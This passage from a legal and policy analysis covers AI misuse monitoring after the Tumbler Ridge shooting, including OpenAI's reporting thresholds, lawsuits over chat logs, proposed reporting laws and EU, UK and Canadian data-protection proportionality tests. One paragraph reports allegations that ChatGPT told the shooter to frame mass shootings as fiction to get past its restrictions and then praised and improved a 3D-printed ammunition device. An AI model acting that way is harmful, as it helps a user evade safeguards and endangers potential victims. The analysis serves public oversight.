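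It is disputed whether the reviewers themselves thought a report was unnecessary. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI in September, alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) traces the claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. O'Leary's letter does not mention this disagreement. If the allegation is true, the software and the reviewers both worked as intended, and a better classifier would have made no difference.

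ChatGPT's own safeguards may also have failed. According to The Canadian Press, two articles in the magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot told Van Rootselaar how to get round its restrictions by presenting mass shootings as fiction, praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed, and later suggested improvements to it.

### The new threshold

O'Leary wrote in a letter dated 26 February that OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria, so that a report no longer depended on the user giving details of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds its software uses to detect violence.

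O'Leary says OpenAI began consulting experts on the criteria "several months ago", so some of this work may have started before the killings. When a company lowers its threshold, it could apply the new one to accounts it has recently banned. It would have to reread some old chats, but only those of people it had already judged to have broken its rules on violence.

In the letter, OpenAI also promised to work on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". Publishing a count of referrals would be an obvious first step. To judge the new threshold, outsiders would also need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI bans and how many of those users go on to hurt anyone. OpenAI did not report the Tumbler Ridge killer to the police under the old threshold, but one case can't show how many harmless people it will report under the new one.

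### The fight over the chat logs

OpenAI gave the second account to the police but has resisted requests from other authorities. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026).

The province's privacy commissioner, who is independent of the government, had also asked for information about OpenAI's policies and ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar, but OpenAI didn't comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to produce the information. In October, OpenAI asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

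The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal information in its answers and whether that use is appropriate, given that the answers might influence what people do. It doesn't address whether OpenAI should have called the police. To protect users' privacy, the privacy regulator wants access to a user's conversations, because it can't assess how ChatGPT used her information without seeing what it wrote.

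Survivors and families have sued too. Those who filed on 2 September allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). In these cases, OpenAI and Altman tried to keep all the chat logs secret, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, apart from conversations about making weapons and explosives. She declined to remove sexual material because ChatGPT's responses to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems are central to the cases.

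The public has a strong interest in these logs, but they will expose a teenager's private conversations to anyone who reads them. Neither the police nor the province had asked the judge to keep the logs secret.

### From a shooting to a pathogen or a hack

Tumbler Ridge was a shooting, so only some of its lessons apply to biology and cybersecurity. One lesson that does apply is that a ban alone doesn't stop a determined person. Van Rootselaar got around a ban by opening one new account, and the hackers and resellers in Anthropic's threat reports used thousands.

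Imminence is a better test for a planned shooting than for a planned epidemic. Someone trying to grow a dangerous virus might need months of laboratory work and have no date or target in mind. OpenAI's newer criteria are more flexible about details, but O'Leary still describes them as a test for imminent violence. A company that applied them literally to biology might wait until the virus existed to report the person. Separate criteria for biology would work better, based on how far the work has progressed and whether the person has materials and a laboratory.

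Those criteria would also have to cover cases with much weaker evidence of intent. Unlike a conversation about shooting people, the student's question about growing flu viruses isn't obviously alarming, and a police officer may be less able than OpenAI's reviewer to tell whether it is for coursework or a weapon. Before any report, it would be sensible to consult a virologist about the conversation, with the student's name removed.

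The legal emergency exception may be too narrow for cyberattacks. An attack on a hospital could put lives in immediate danger, but the theft of a bank's customer records probably wouldn't. Companies can often warn the victim of a cyberattack instead, as Anthropic did after the 2025 espionage campaign, though they can't warn anyone in the same way about an unfinished pathogen. A warning can stop an attack sooner than a police investigation, and the victim doesn't need the attacker's whole chat history.

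### Should the law require a report?

After the shooting, some Canadian experts argued that companies shouldn't have this much discretion. Freezenet's *Canadian Government Considers Expanding Online Harms Bill to Include AI* reproduces remarks by Helen Hayes of McGill's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, who called internal flagging "without a clear, legally defined escalation path" insufficient. Law professor Emily Laidlaw told the radio station 620 CKRM that Parliament could set a minimum standard, but that it probably wouldn't differ much from the policy OpenAI said it already had. If she is right, such a law might not have changed anything in June 2025.

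De Mello Barreto gives another reason for reporting, especially in cases involving biology or hacking. A banned user can switch to another model, whose provider doesn't know about the ban. A central body that received reports could warn the other companies.

Banks already work under rules of this kind. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires them to keep records of customers and transactions and to report transactions above set amounts. They must also file suspicious-activity reports when they suspect crimes such as money laundering. The Supreme Court upheld the act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). It noted that the government still needed legal process to obtain the banks' records, and that the rules covered specific kinds of transactions with a clear connection to law enforcement.

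The analogy with banks is weaker for conversations. A bank can apply a dollar threshold, but no such figure exists for how alarming a chat is. Chats can also reveal much more than payments. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about phone location records, the Supreme Court considered how revealing the data were, how much they covered and whether people could avoid their collection. De Mello Barreto thinks chats raise concerns on all three points, but least on the third, because people choose what to type. Courts might therefore demand stronger safeguards than they did for banks.

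### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. Under the private search doctrine, the police can generally use what OpenAI finds in a chat through its own monitoring. But if the government sufficiently encourages or takes part in the search, a court can treat it as the government's own, which would normally require a warrant.

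The child-abuse law has generally survived this challenge because it requires companies to report what they find but doesn't require them to search. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching." Lawmakers could create a similar reporting duty for biological weapons. A law that required companies to scan every chat for signs of such weapons would be much more vulnerable to challenge, and if a court threw out the evidence, the prosecution of a real attacker could fail.

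If companies have to report only what they find, they have a reason to find less. De Mello Barreto points out that Meta reports abuse images from public Facebook feeds but can't detect them in encrypted WhatsApp messages. Private Safety Processing could have a similar effect, since OpenAI's staff would see only an alert's category and severity and would have little to put in a report.

A company that could be punished for failing to report might report too much. In the earlier example, two stages of software flagged about 1,000 attackers and 12,000 innocent users a week. If reviewers reported every attacker and cleared 95% of the innocent users, they would report about 600 innocent people a week, and 63% of their reports would be correct. If fear of a fine made them clear only half of the innocent users, they would report 6,000 innocent people a week, and only 14% of their reports would be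 correct. The police would catch no more attackers but would have to investigate more than four times as many people.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy objects that a law focused on reporting would make companies disclose private conversations on a large scale, and would rely on a last resort when better design might have prevented the danger. The Canadian law professor Geist (2026) adds that companies would almost inevitably have to analyse private conversations to find dangerous users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do this, so his objection is stronger against a duty to search than against a duty to report what a company has already found.

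A narrow law could avoid some of these problems. De Mello Barreto suggests that it could restrict software to looking for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, forbid companies to transfer unflagged chats in bulk, and require them to delete records after a set time. It could also bar the police from using the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm. Without this last limit, a mistaken report about a virus could lead to a prosecution over drugs mentioned in the same chat.

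### Bills in Canada and the United States

Canada's main proposal, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), was introduced in June. It would make operators of regulated chatbots tell a new regulator what criteria they use, "if any", to decide whether to notify the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. It would not require operators to report such threats, and a company with no criteria could apparently comply by saying so.

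The operators would also have to state how many times they notified police and which forces they notified. They would have to publish much of this, but not the circumstances of each case or anything that could prejudice an investigation. The bill could therefore produce the count of voluntary referrals that OpenAI doesn't publish. It would reveal little about cybersecurity, because most cyberattacks don't threaten anyone's life.

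Another clause would require a chatbot to interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone and direct them to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill has a provision headed "Proactive search of content not required", but the software would have to check what people write to know when to interrupt. It can run that check without storing the chat or showing it to an employee.

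Critics still expect the bill to increase surveillance. An Epoch Times article on its AI provisions argues that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, will push companies to monitor more than they need to. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that the government has a majority and that the committee studying the bill had one day of public testimony left in early December. The committee will consider amendments in the new year.

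As introduced in March 2026, a separate proposal called Bill C-22 would let police obtain subscriber information on "reasonable grounds to suspect" instead of the stricter "reasonable grounds to believe", as the campaign group JCCF (2026) explains. It would also let Canadian courts authorise police to request this information directly from foreign companies, which would probably make it easier to identify the person behind a ChatGPT account.

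American proposals mostly deal with problems other than reporting dangerous users. The GUARD Act, which a Senate committee approved unanimously, would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots encourage them to harm themselves or commit violence. The summary from Senator Hawley's office lists no duty to report dangerous users. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the House in July, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents. The examples in PYMNTS, a business news site, involve models that try to escape human control, not people who misuse them.

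State legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). One California bill, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, proposed that a companion chatbot stop responding after a "credible crisis expression" until a human moderator had reviewed the message. Such a law would require a company to show an employee some of its users' most private messages, even if the company would rather leave the first response to software.

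## How data protection law tests proportionality

If an EU country passed a law like the California bill on crisis messages, a court could ask whether the law's intrusion on users' privacy was proportionate. Courts developed this test mainly to restrain governments. Companies face similar questions under EU data protection law, even when they monitor users on their own initiative.

### The four questions

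The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and communications in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Under Article 52(1), any limit on these rights must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be proportionate and necessary, and genuinely serve a public interest that the EU recognises or protect the rights of other people.

Suppose a government required every chatbot company to keep all conversations about biology for ten years, in order to prevent epidemics. A court would ask four questions about that law:

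1. Does it have a proper aim? Preventing epidemics easily qualifies.
2. Is it suitable, meaning that it helps achieve the aim? It doesn't have to catch every attacker, so a few cases in which old chats exposed a plot would probably be enough.
3. Is it necessary? The law fails if keeping the chats for one year, or keeping only flagged chats, would protect the public just as well.
4. Does it strike a fair balance? Even if no milder law worked as well, the extra safety might not justify ten years of records on every nurse and student who asked about a virus.

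The EU's Court of Justice allows limits on privacy only as far as they are strictly necessary, so many cases depend on whether a less intrusive measure would work. A court needs evidence about the alternatives to decide this, and often only the body doing the monitoring has that evidence.

### The version for companies

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, which includes chats linked to an account. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. If a hospital's staff use a model through an API, the hospital is normally the controller and the AI company its processor. But a processor that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, so an AI company that checks the hospital's traffic to enforce its own safety rules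 may have to justify those checks itself.

A controller needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6. Consent is a poor fit for misuse monitoring, because an attacker could refuse or withdraw it. The most natural ground is legitimate interests, which the Court of Justice applies in three steps:

1. The company or someone else must have a legitimate interest in using the data.
2. The use must be necessary, meaning that the company couldn't reasonably achieve the same result just as effectively with less intrusion.
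3. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

The test has no separate step for suitability, but monitoring that achieves nothing can't be necessary. The third step depends partly on whether users could reasonably have expected this use of their data and whether they are children.

The GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, accept preventing fraud and protecting computer networks as legitimate interests. Looking for criminals on behalf of the police is harder to justify. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a private company can't in principle rely on an interest in sharing information with law enforcement to prevent, detect and prosecute crime, because this is unrelated to its commercial activity. That reasoning wouldn't apply if the law required the company to share the information.

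An AI company has a better argument if it monitors chats to stop its own model from helping an attacker. Under another recital, a company may tell the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases. The legitimate-interests ground therefore seems to give much clearer support for reporting what a company finds while protecting its service than for searching chats mainly to help the police.

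Article 5 adds rules that apply whichever ground the company uses. Data minimisation means the company may use only the data it needs for its purpose. A reviewer who can clear the microbiology student from one exchange shouldn't read her other chats. Storage limitation requires the company to delete or anonymise data once it no longer needs them in identifiable form. The company must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. If a regulator asks why it keeps text for 30 days, it has to explain why it needs that long, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that a week would be enough.

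Users can object under Article 21 to processing based on legitimate interests. The company must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons that override the user's interests or needs the data for a legal claim. It could presumably show such reasons for a suspected attacker, but it would have more trouble if a reviewer had cleared the user and the user objected only to further storage of the flagged chat.

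### Health, suspected crimes and automatic bans

Article 9 gives special protection to data about health, sex life, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and a few other subjects. A company can't use such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one. The exceptions include explicit consent, information that the person has clearly made public, and a substantial public interest set out in law.

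Chats contain a lot of sensitive data. The Court held in the Meta case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive. Data can also be sensitive if they reveal a protected fact indirectly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation.

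Taken literally, these rulings could restrict much more than monitoring, since a chatbot can't answer a question about a rash without using health data. The Court was more flexible with search engines in *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), where it applied the prohibition to Google only within the limits of the company's responsibilities, powers and capabilities. In practice, Google had to check a link only after someone asked for its removal. An AI company could ask for similar treatment, but it chooses what its classifiers flag and how long to keep the results, so it has more control over its monitoring than a search engine has over other people's websites.

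Under Article 10, a company can process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or if EU or national law authorises the processing and provides safeguards. It's less clear whether a company's own suspicion counts. UK law expressly includes alleged offences, while the GDPR doesn't define the term. In the Google case, the Court included information about criminal proceedings that had not led to a conviction. A record linking a named user to a suspected attempt to make a weapon is similar, so a careful company would look for a national law that authorises processing it.

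Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. They are allowed only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has given explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Losing an account could be serious enough for Article 22 to apply, especially for someone who needs it for work, but being refused an answer to one question probably isn't.

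A company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right because lenders drew strongly on it. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had made automated decisions when it closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. A reviewer needs the authority, time and information to disagree with a flag.

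### Impact assessments and the duty to inform

Article 35 requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The article specifically mentions large-scale use of sensitive or criminal-offence data. The company must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and explain how it will reduce them. If a high risk would remain, the company must consult the regulator before starting. It doesn't have to publish the assessment, so users may never learn what alternatives it considered.

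When a company collects data from users, it must tell them directly its purposes, its legal ground, and how long it will store the data, or the criteria for setting that period. It must also name the recipients or at least describe their categories.

In 2025 the Court of Justice clarified whose point of view matters for this duty. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, without having told them it would do so. The board argued that it didn't have to tell them, because Deloitte couldn't identify the writers.

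The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). According to the legal news service eucrim, the Court held that the transparency duty applies when the controller collects the data and depends on the controller's own ability to identify people. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the law firm Clifford Chance points out in *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) that the GDPR contains the same definition of personal data and the same transparency duties.

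Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily, in which contractors rated ChatGPT conversations without seeing usernames. On this reading, OpenAI had to inform users at the time it collected their chats, even if contractors couldn't work out who wrote them. That follows from the judgment, but the judgment doesn't settle how prominent the notice must be, or whether a phrase like "service providers" makes it clear enough to users that a stranger may read their chats.

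### Mass retention of communications data

The Court of Justice has applied the proportionality test most fully to laws that required telephone and internet companies to store metadata for the police. This metadata included who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of calls or messages.

In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that required member states to make telecom providers keep traffic and location data for between six months and two years. The Court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the data could be useful, but found that the directive went further than necessary. It covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no connection to crime. It also lacked objective criteria for choosing the storage period, adequate protection against abuse, and any requirement that a court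 or independent body approve access.

In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), a case about Swedish and British data retention laws, the EU Court of Justice held that EU law forbids general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data, even to fight serious crime. Countries could still require targeted retention if objective evidence linked particular people or places to serious crime, and if they limited which data was kept and for how long. Except in urgent cases, a court or independent body had to approve access in advance. The authorities also had to notify the people affected once doing so could no longer harm an investigation.

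France and Belgium then argued that they couldn't protect national security under such strict rules. The Court gave them part of what they wanted in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which set different conditions for different kinds of data:

| What companies store | When a state may require it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | A serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Limited but renewable period; review by a court or independent body |
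| Traffic and location data for particular people or places | Serious crime or serious threats to public security | Objective criteria and a limited period |
| Everyone's IP addresses at the source of a connection | Serious crime or serious threats to public security | Period no longer than strictly necessary |
| Users' names and similar identity details | Crime in general | Clear legal safeguards |
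| Existing records that an authority orders a company to freeze | Serious crime or a threat to national security | Limited period and judicial review |

Concrete evidence that a group was preparing an attack might meet the condition for storing everyone's data while the danger lasted, but an ongoing fear that someone might one day build a biological weapon probably wouldn't.

The same judgment dealt with software that searches everyone's metadata for signs of terrorism, which resembles misuse monitoring more closely than storage alone does. The Court allowed this only during the same kind of serious threat to national security. The software's criteria had to be specific and reliable, and couldn't rest on sensitive data alone. Because the analysis produces errors, a person had to re-examine every positive result before the authorities acted against anyone.

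A short storage period isn't enough to justify general retention. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the Court rejected a German law that required companies to keep location data for four weeks and other traffic data for ten. It reasoned that even a few weeks of such records could reveal a person's habits, movements and social contacts.

How a company stores data can matter more than how much it stores. In 2024, in a second *La Quadrature du Net* case, the full Court allowed France to use stored IP addresses against online copyright infringement, a much less serious offence than terrorism. The Court required companies to keep the addresses strictly separate from other records, so that nobody could combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life.

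### From governments to companies

These rulings don't directly decide whether a company may monitor its own service. They concern laws that forced companies to store data for the authorities. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. A company can't arrest anyone, and its users can usually choose a competitor. It may also need to store a chat so that the user can continue it the next day. The Charter also protects the company's freedom to run a business.

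But a company's monitoring is more intrusive in some ways. A chat contains a person's own words, while the retained metadata showed only the circumstances of a call or message. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court found that the directive left the essence of privacy intact partly because it didn't cover the content of communications. In *Schrems* (2015), it held that a law giving public authorities general access to that content violates the essence of privacy. A government that demanded access to every chat might therefore lose before a court reached the four questions.

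The rulings still help regulators assess companies because courts interpret the GDPR in light of the Charter, and the third step of the legitimate-interests test weighs users' fundamental rights. They identify what makes monitoring more or less intrusive: how many people it covers, how long the data are kept, who approves access and whether affected people find out. A regulator could consider all of these without requiring a company to get a warrant before every review.

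EU legislators have already applied the Charter to voluntary monitoring. Their regulation on message scanning, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), acknowledges that companies interfere with the privacy of all their users when they voluntarily look for child abuse. It then restates the conditions in Article 52(1). This is the closest EU precedent for misuse monitoring by private companies.

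### Scanning private messages for child abuse

The ePrivacy Directive, which supplements the GDPR, protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. Since 21 December 2020 it has covered messaging and webmail services, which could previously scan for child sexual abuse under the GDPR alone. The EU therefore created a temporary exception for this scanning in 2021 and later extended it until 3 April 2026.

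The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that Parliament rejected a further extension of the ePrivacy exception in March 2026, by 311 votes to 228. Parliament had wanted a shorter, narrower extension but couldn't agree on one with the Council, which represents member states, so the exception lapsed. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning anyway, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*. Their decision shows that legal uncertainty alone may not stop a company from monitoring if it considers the purpose important enough.

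The EU adopted a new exception in July, which applies until 3 April 2028. It doesn't give companies a legal ground under the GDPR, so they still need one. It also sets conditions that are much more detailed than the GDPR's general principles:

- The company must use the least intrusive technology available, complete an impact assessment and consult the regulator.
- Software that scans text may detect patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what the communication is about, a condition that a language model writing summaries of chats could hardly meet.
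- A person must confirm any suspected grooming or previously unknown image before the company reports it.
- The company must tell users clearly that it scans, and give them a way to complain.
- It must delete data on suspected abuse when it no longer strictly needs them, and after 12 months at the latest.
- It must publish a yearly report that includes the number and ratio of false positives for each technology.

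The exception doesn't cover audio or end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. It also limits use of the data to a short list of purposes connected with child abuse, so a company couldn't rely on it to scan messages for malware or pathogens.

Regulators have been much more critical of software that interprets text than of software that matches images with known abuse material. When the European Commission proposed permanent rules in 2022, it cited Microsoft's experience with a tool that detects grooming. Of every 100 conversations the tool flagged, reviewers excluded 12, a precision of 88%. At that rate, staff reviewing 100,000 flagged conversations would read 12,000 innocent ones.

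The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor assessed these plans in *Joint Opinion 4/2022*. They concluded that scanning private messages for grooming and unknown images went beyond what was necessary and proportionate, partly because the technology was intrusive, relied on probabilities and made errors. This is a demanding precedent for misuse monitoring, which also depends on scoring text. However, the opinion concerned orders that would force companies to scan, so its conclusion doesn't automatically apply to voluntary checks.

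The 2026 exception requires companies to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible" but sets no maximum error rate. That leaves room for technology to improve, but a company with many false positives could claim to comply because no other company does better. The mandatory reports should at least let regulators compare companies.

Negotiations on the permanent law were still under way in early December 2026. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community that draws on a leaked German diplomatic cable from November, at least nine governments wanted to let companies voluntarily search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted searches limited to specific users and known images, with prior approval. The two sides had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. Their remaining disagreement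 is largely about necessity, since Parliament's approach would protect people who aren't under suspicion but could miss offenders nobody has noticed.

### Does a chatbot count as a communications service?

The scanning rules apply to "interpersonal communications services". EU telecoms law defines these as services that let a limited number of people exchange information directly and interactively, with the people involved choosing who receives it. The 2026 regulation gives messaging, webmail and internet calls as examples but doesn't mention chatbots.

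An ordinary conversation with ChatGPT or Claude probably falls outside the definition because the software replying isn't a person, and because the user is writing to the company's own system rather than sending a message through it to someone else. The recitals to the telecoms directive support a counterargument, since they include some communications with companies as long as a human is on at least one side. But that passage seems to be about businesses that exchange messages with people, and applying it to a language model would stretch it considerably.

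The answer could differ between features of the same app. Messages that people send each other in a group chat look much more like interpersonal communications, even if the chat includes a model. The same is true of messages to a friend on WhatsApp, even if the app also contains a chatbot.

If a chatbot were a communications service, the company would need users' consent or a specific exception to examine their conversations for misuse, and the 2026 exception covers only child abuse. Otherwise, the company can rely on the GDPR alone. A person who confides in a chatbot may then have weaker protection than someone who sends the same words to a friend, because the legislators who made this distinction were thinking about services that connect people.

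### Canada and the UK

PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, allows them to collect, use or disclose personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. This limit applies even if the user has consented, so a company can't justify excessive monitoring by including it in its terms of service.

Canadian courts and the federal privacy commissioner consider how sensitive the information is, whether the company has a genuine business need and whether the practice meets that need effectively. They also ask whether a less intrusive method would bring comparable benefits at a comparable cost, and whether the loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits. In *Turner v. Telus* (2005), the Federal Court used these factors to uphold a telephone company's use of employees' voiceprints to control access to its systems. The court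 considered the security benefits, the limited use of the voiceprints and how Telus protected them.

The Canadian test resembles the EU's four questions but refers to cost more explicitly, so a company could argue that an alternative was technically possible but too expensive. British Columbia's own privacy law has a similar standard, which helps explain why the province's commissioner asked whether ChatGPT had used personal information appropriately in the Tumbler Ridge case.

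The UK has its own version of the GDPR. In 2024 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published *Content moderation and data protection*, which covers services that check what users post and act on the result. Under the guidance, these services should use only the personal information they need. They can often judge content by itself, but may consider context such as the user's earlier behaviour if they need it to decide fairly. They should also identify automated decisions with serious effects and give users ways to challenge them. The guidance deals mainly with material that users share with others, so it's only a partial guide to private chats with a model.

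British legislators have since made monitoring easier to justify. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a list of "recognised legitimate interests" that includes preventing and detecting crime. A company relying on one must still show that the processing is necessary, but it no longer has to balance its interest against the user's rights. The act also relaxed the rules on automated decisions that don't use sensitive data, but kept the user's right to an explanation, to human intervention and to challenge the result.

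### Pending changes to the GDPR

The EU may move in a similar direction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would recognise developing and operating AI systems as a possible legitimate interest. The package would also narrow the definition of personal data and change Article 22.

The Council resisted at first. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early Council text that dropped the changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data. In April, a second draft also rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On 21 October, the Council agreed a position that kept the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus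 negotiating stance*, but brought back the AI provision from Article 88c as Article 88bis.

In *AI*, the privacy campaign group noyb argues that this version would automatically give companies an overriding legitimate interest when they use personal data "in the context of AI". The Council text refers to users' right to object and to companies' general duty to comply. As noyb points out, both would apply without the new article, so restating them adds little protection.

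If noyb is right about the wording, an AI company could argue that running a classifier over users' chats counts as processing in the context of AI, and that the company no longer has to balance its interests against those of its users. It would still need to comply with the GDPR's other rules, including those on criminal-offence data and automated decisions. The Court of Justice could also interpret the article narrowly or strike it down, because the Charter ranks above the GDPR.

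None of this was law in early December 2026. Parliament has to agree its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, had paused the talks, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business lobby Svenskt Näringsliv. For now, a company that relies on legitimate interests in the EU has to pass all three steps of the test.

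## Applying the test to current practice

No court or data protection authority appears to have ruled on whether an AI company may monitor chats for biological or cyber misuse, so any verdict on the companies' current practices is a prediction based on the legal tests. Existing decisions mostly concern how companies train their models, but some of the reasoning also applies to monitoring.

### Decisions in Italy, Ireland and Canada

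In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million on grounds that did not concern misuse monitoring. Constantin attributes €9 million of the fine to using personal data without an adequate legal basis. The Garante alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT's models without first identifying a legal basis, explained its use of data poorly and failed to check users' ages. It also accused the company of failing to report the March 2023 leak of chat titles and failing to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

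The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) annulled the decision in March after OpenAI appealed. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU base leads on cross-border cases. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, more than eight months before the fine, so the court held that the Garante should have handed the case over. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR.

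*Establish, Then Escape?* (Christakis and Monga, 2026) finds the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive and warns that it leaves a gap in enforcement around the launch of AI products. That gap is already visible because the fine no longer stands, and *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) describes it as the only final GDPR decision of its kind on generative AI in Europe.

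Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads oversight of OpenAI, and much of its work on AI is out of public view. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the commission tries to influence a product before the company starts using people's data. The commission may therefore have seen a company's legal case for misuse monitoring that the public hasn't.

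Several companies had planned to train models on messages that their AI agents could read in users' email and messaging accounts. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) called such training "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" that breaks the GDPR. The companies agreed not to do it. The statement doesn't discuss safety checks.

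Canadian regulators have come closest to testing whether a company's use of chats is proportionate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarises the findings that four privacy authorities published in May 2026 on how OpenAI had developed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The authorities accepted that training on users' chats helped improve the answers. They also accepted that the benefits were proportionate to the remaining privacy risk, partly because OpenAI had separated the chats from user accounts and filtered out some personal information.

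But three of the four authorities found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because the chats could contain sensitive information and many users probably didn't know that human trainers might read them. All four also criticised OpenAI for releasing the models before it had finalised a formal policy on storage and deletion. A company can evidently pass the proportionality test and still break the law because its users didn't know what it did with their chats.

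The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* reports that the federal office considers the complaint against OpenAI conditionally resolved, while British Columbia and Alberta consider it unresolved because they have stricter consent rules for data collected from the web. OpenAI promised to tell signed-out ChatGPT users, before their first prompt, that their chats may be reviewed and used for training. It could add a sentence about safety review to the same notice.

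### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include biological weapons and large cyberattacks. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. It gives "monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and/or outputs" as an example of a safety measure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company follows the code, lists classifiers, human review and investigations among the tools for use after a model's launch.

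The Act makes the first of the four proportionality questions easy, because EU legislators have endorsed the aim, but it helps much less with the rest. The code defines an "appropriate" measure as one that is suitable and necessary, which is what the second and third questions test. The code suggests "privacy-preserving logging" as one way to watch how people use a model, and recognises that other EU laws complement it. It does not call for companies to keep everyone's chats for 30 days.

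A company might still argue that the Act gives it a better legal ground than legitimate interests. The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, and users have no right to object to that. But the Act imposes a general duty and leaves the company to choose its methods, so the company would struggle to show that the Act obliges it to scan chats. In 2026, EU bodies were drafting joint guidelines on how the two laws fit together. A final version could come by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

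### Can the risk of a pandemic justify checking everyone?

Companies have described dozens of hacking operations that used their models, so a regulator assessing monitoring for cyber misuse can weigh harm that has already happened. When it assesses monitoring for biological misuse, it has to weigh an attack that may never happen against the privacy of everyone who uses the service.

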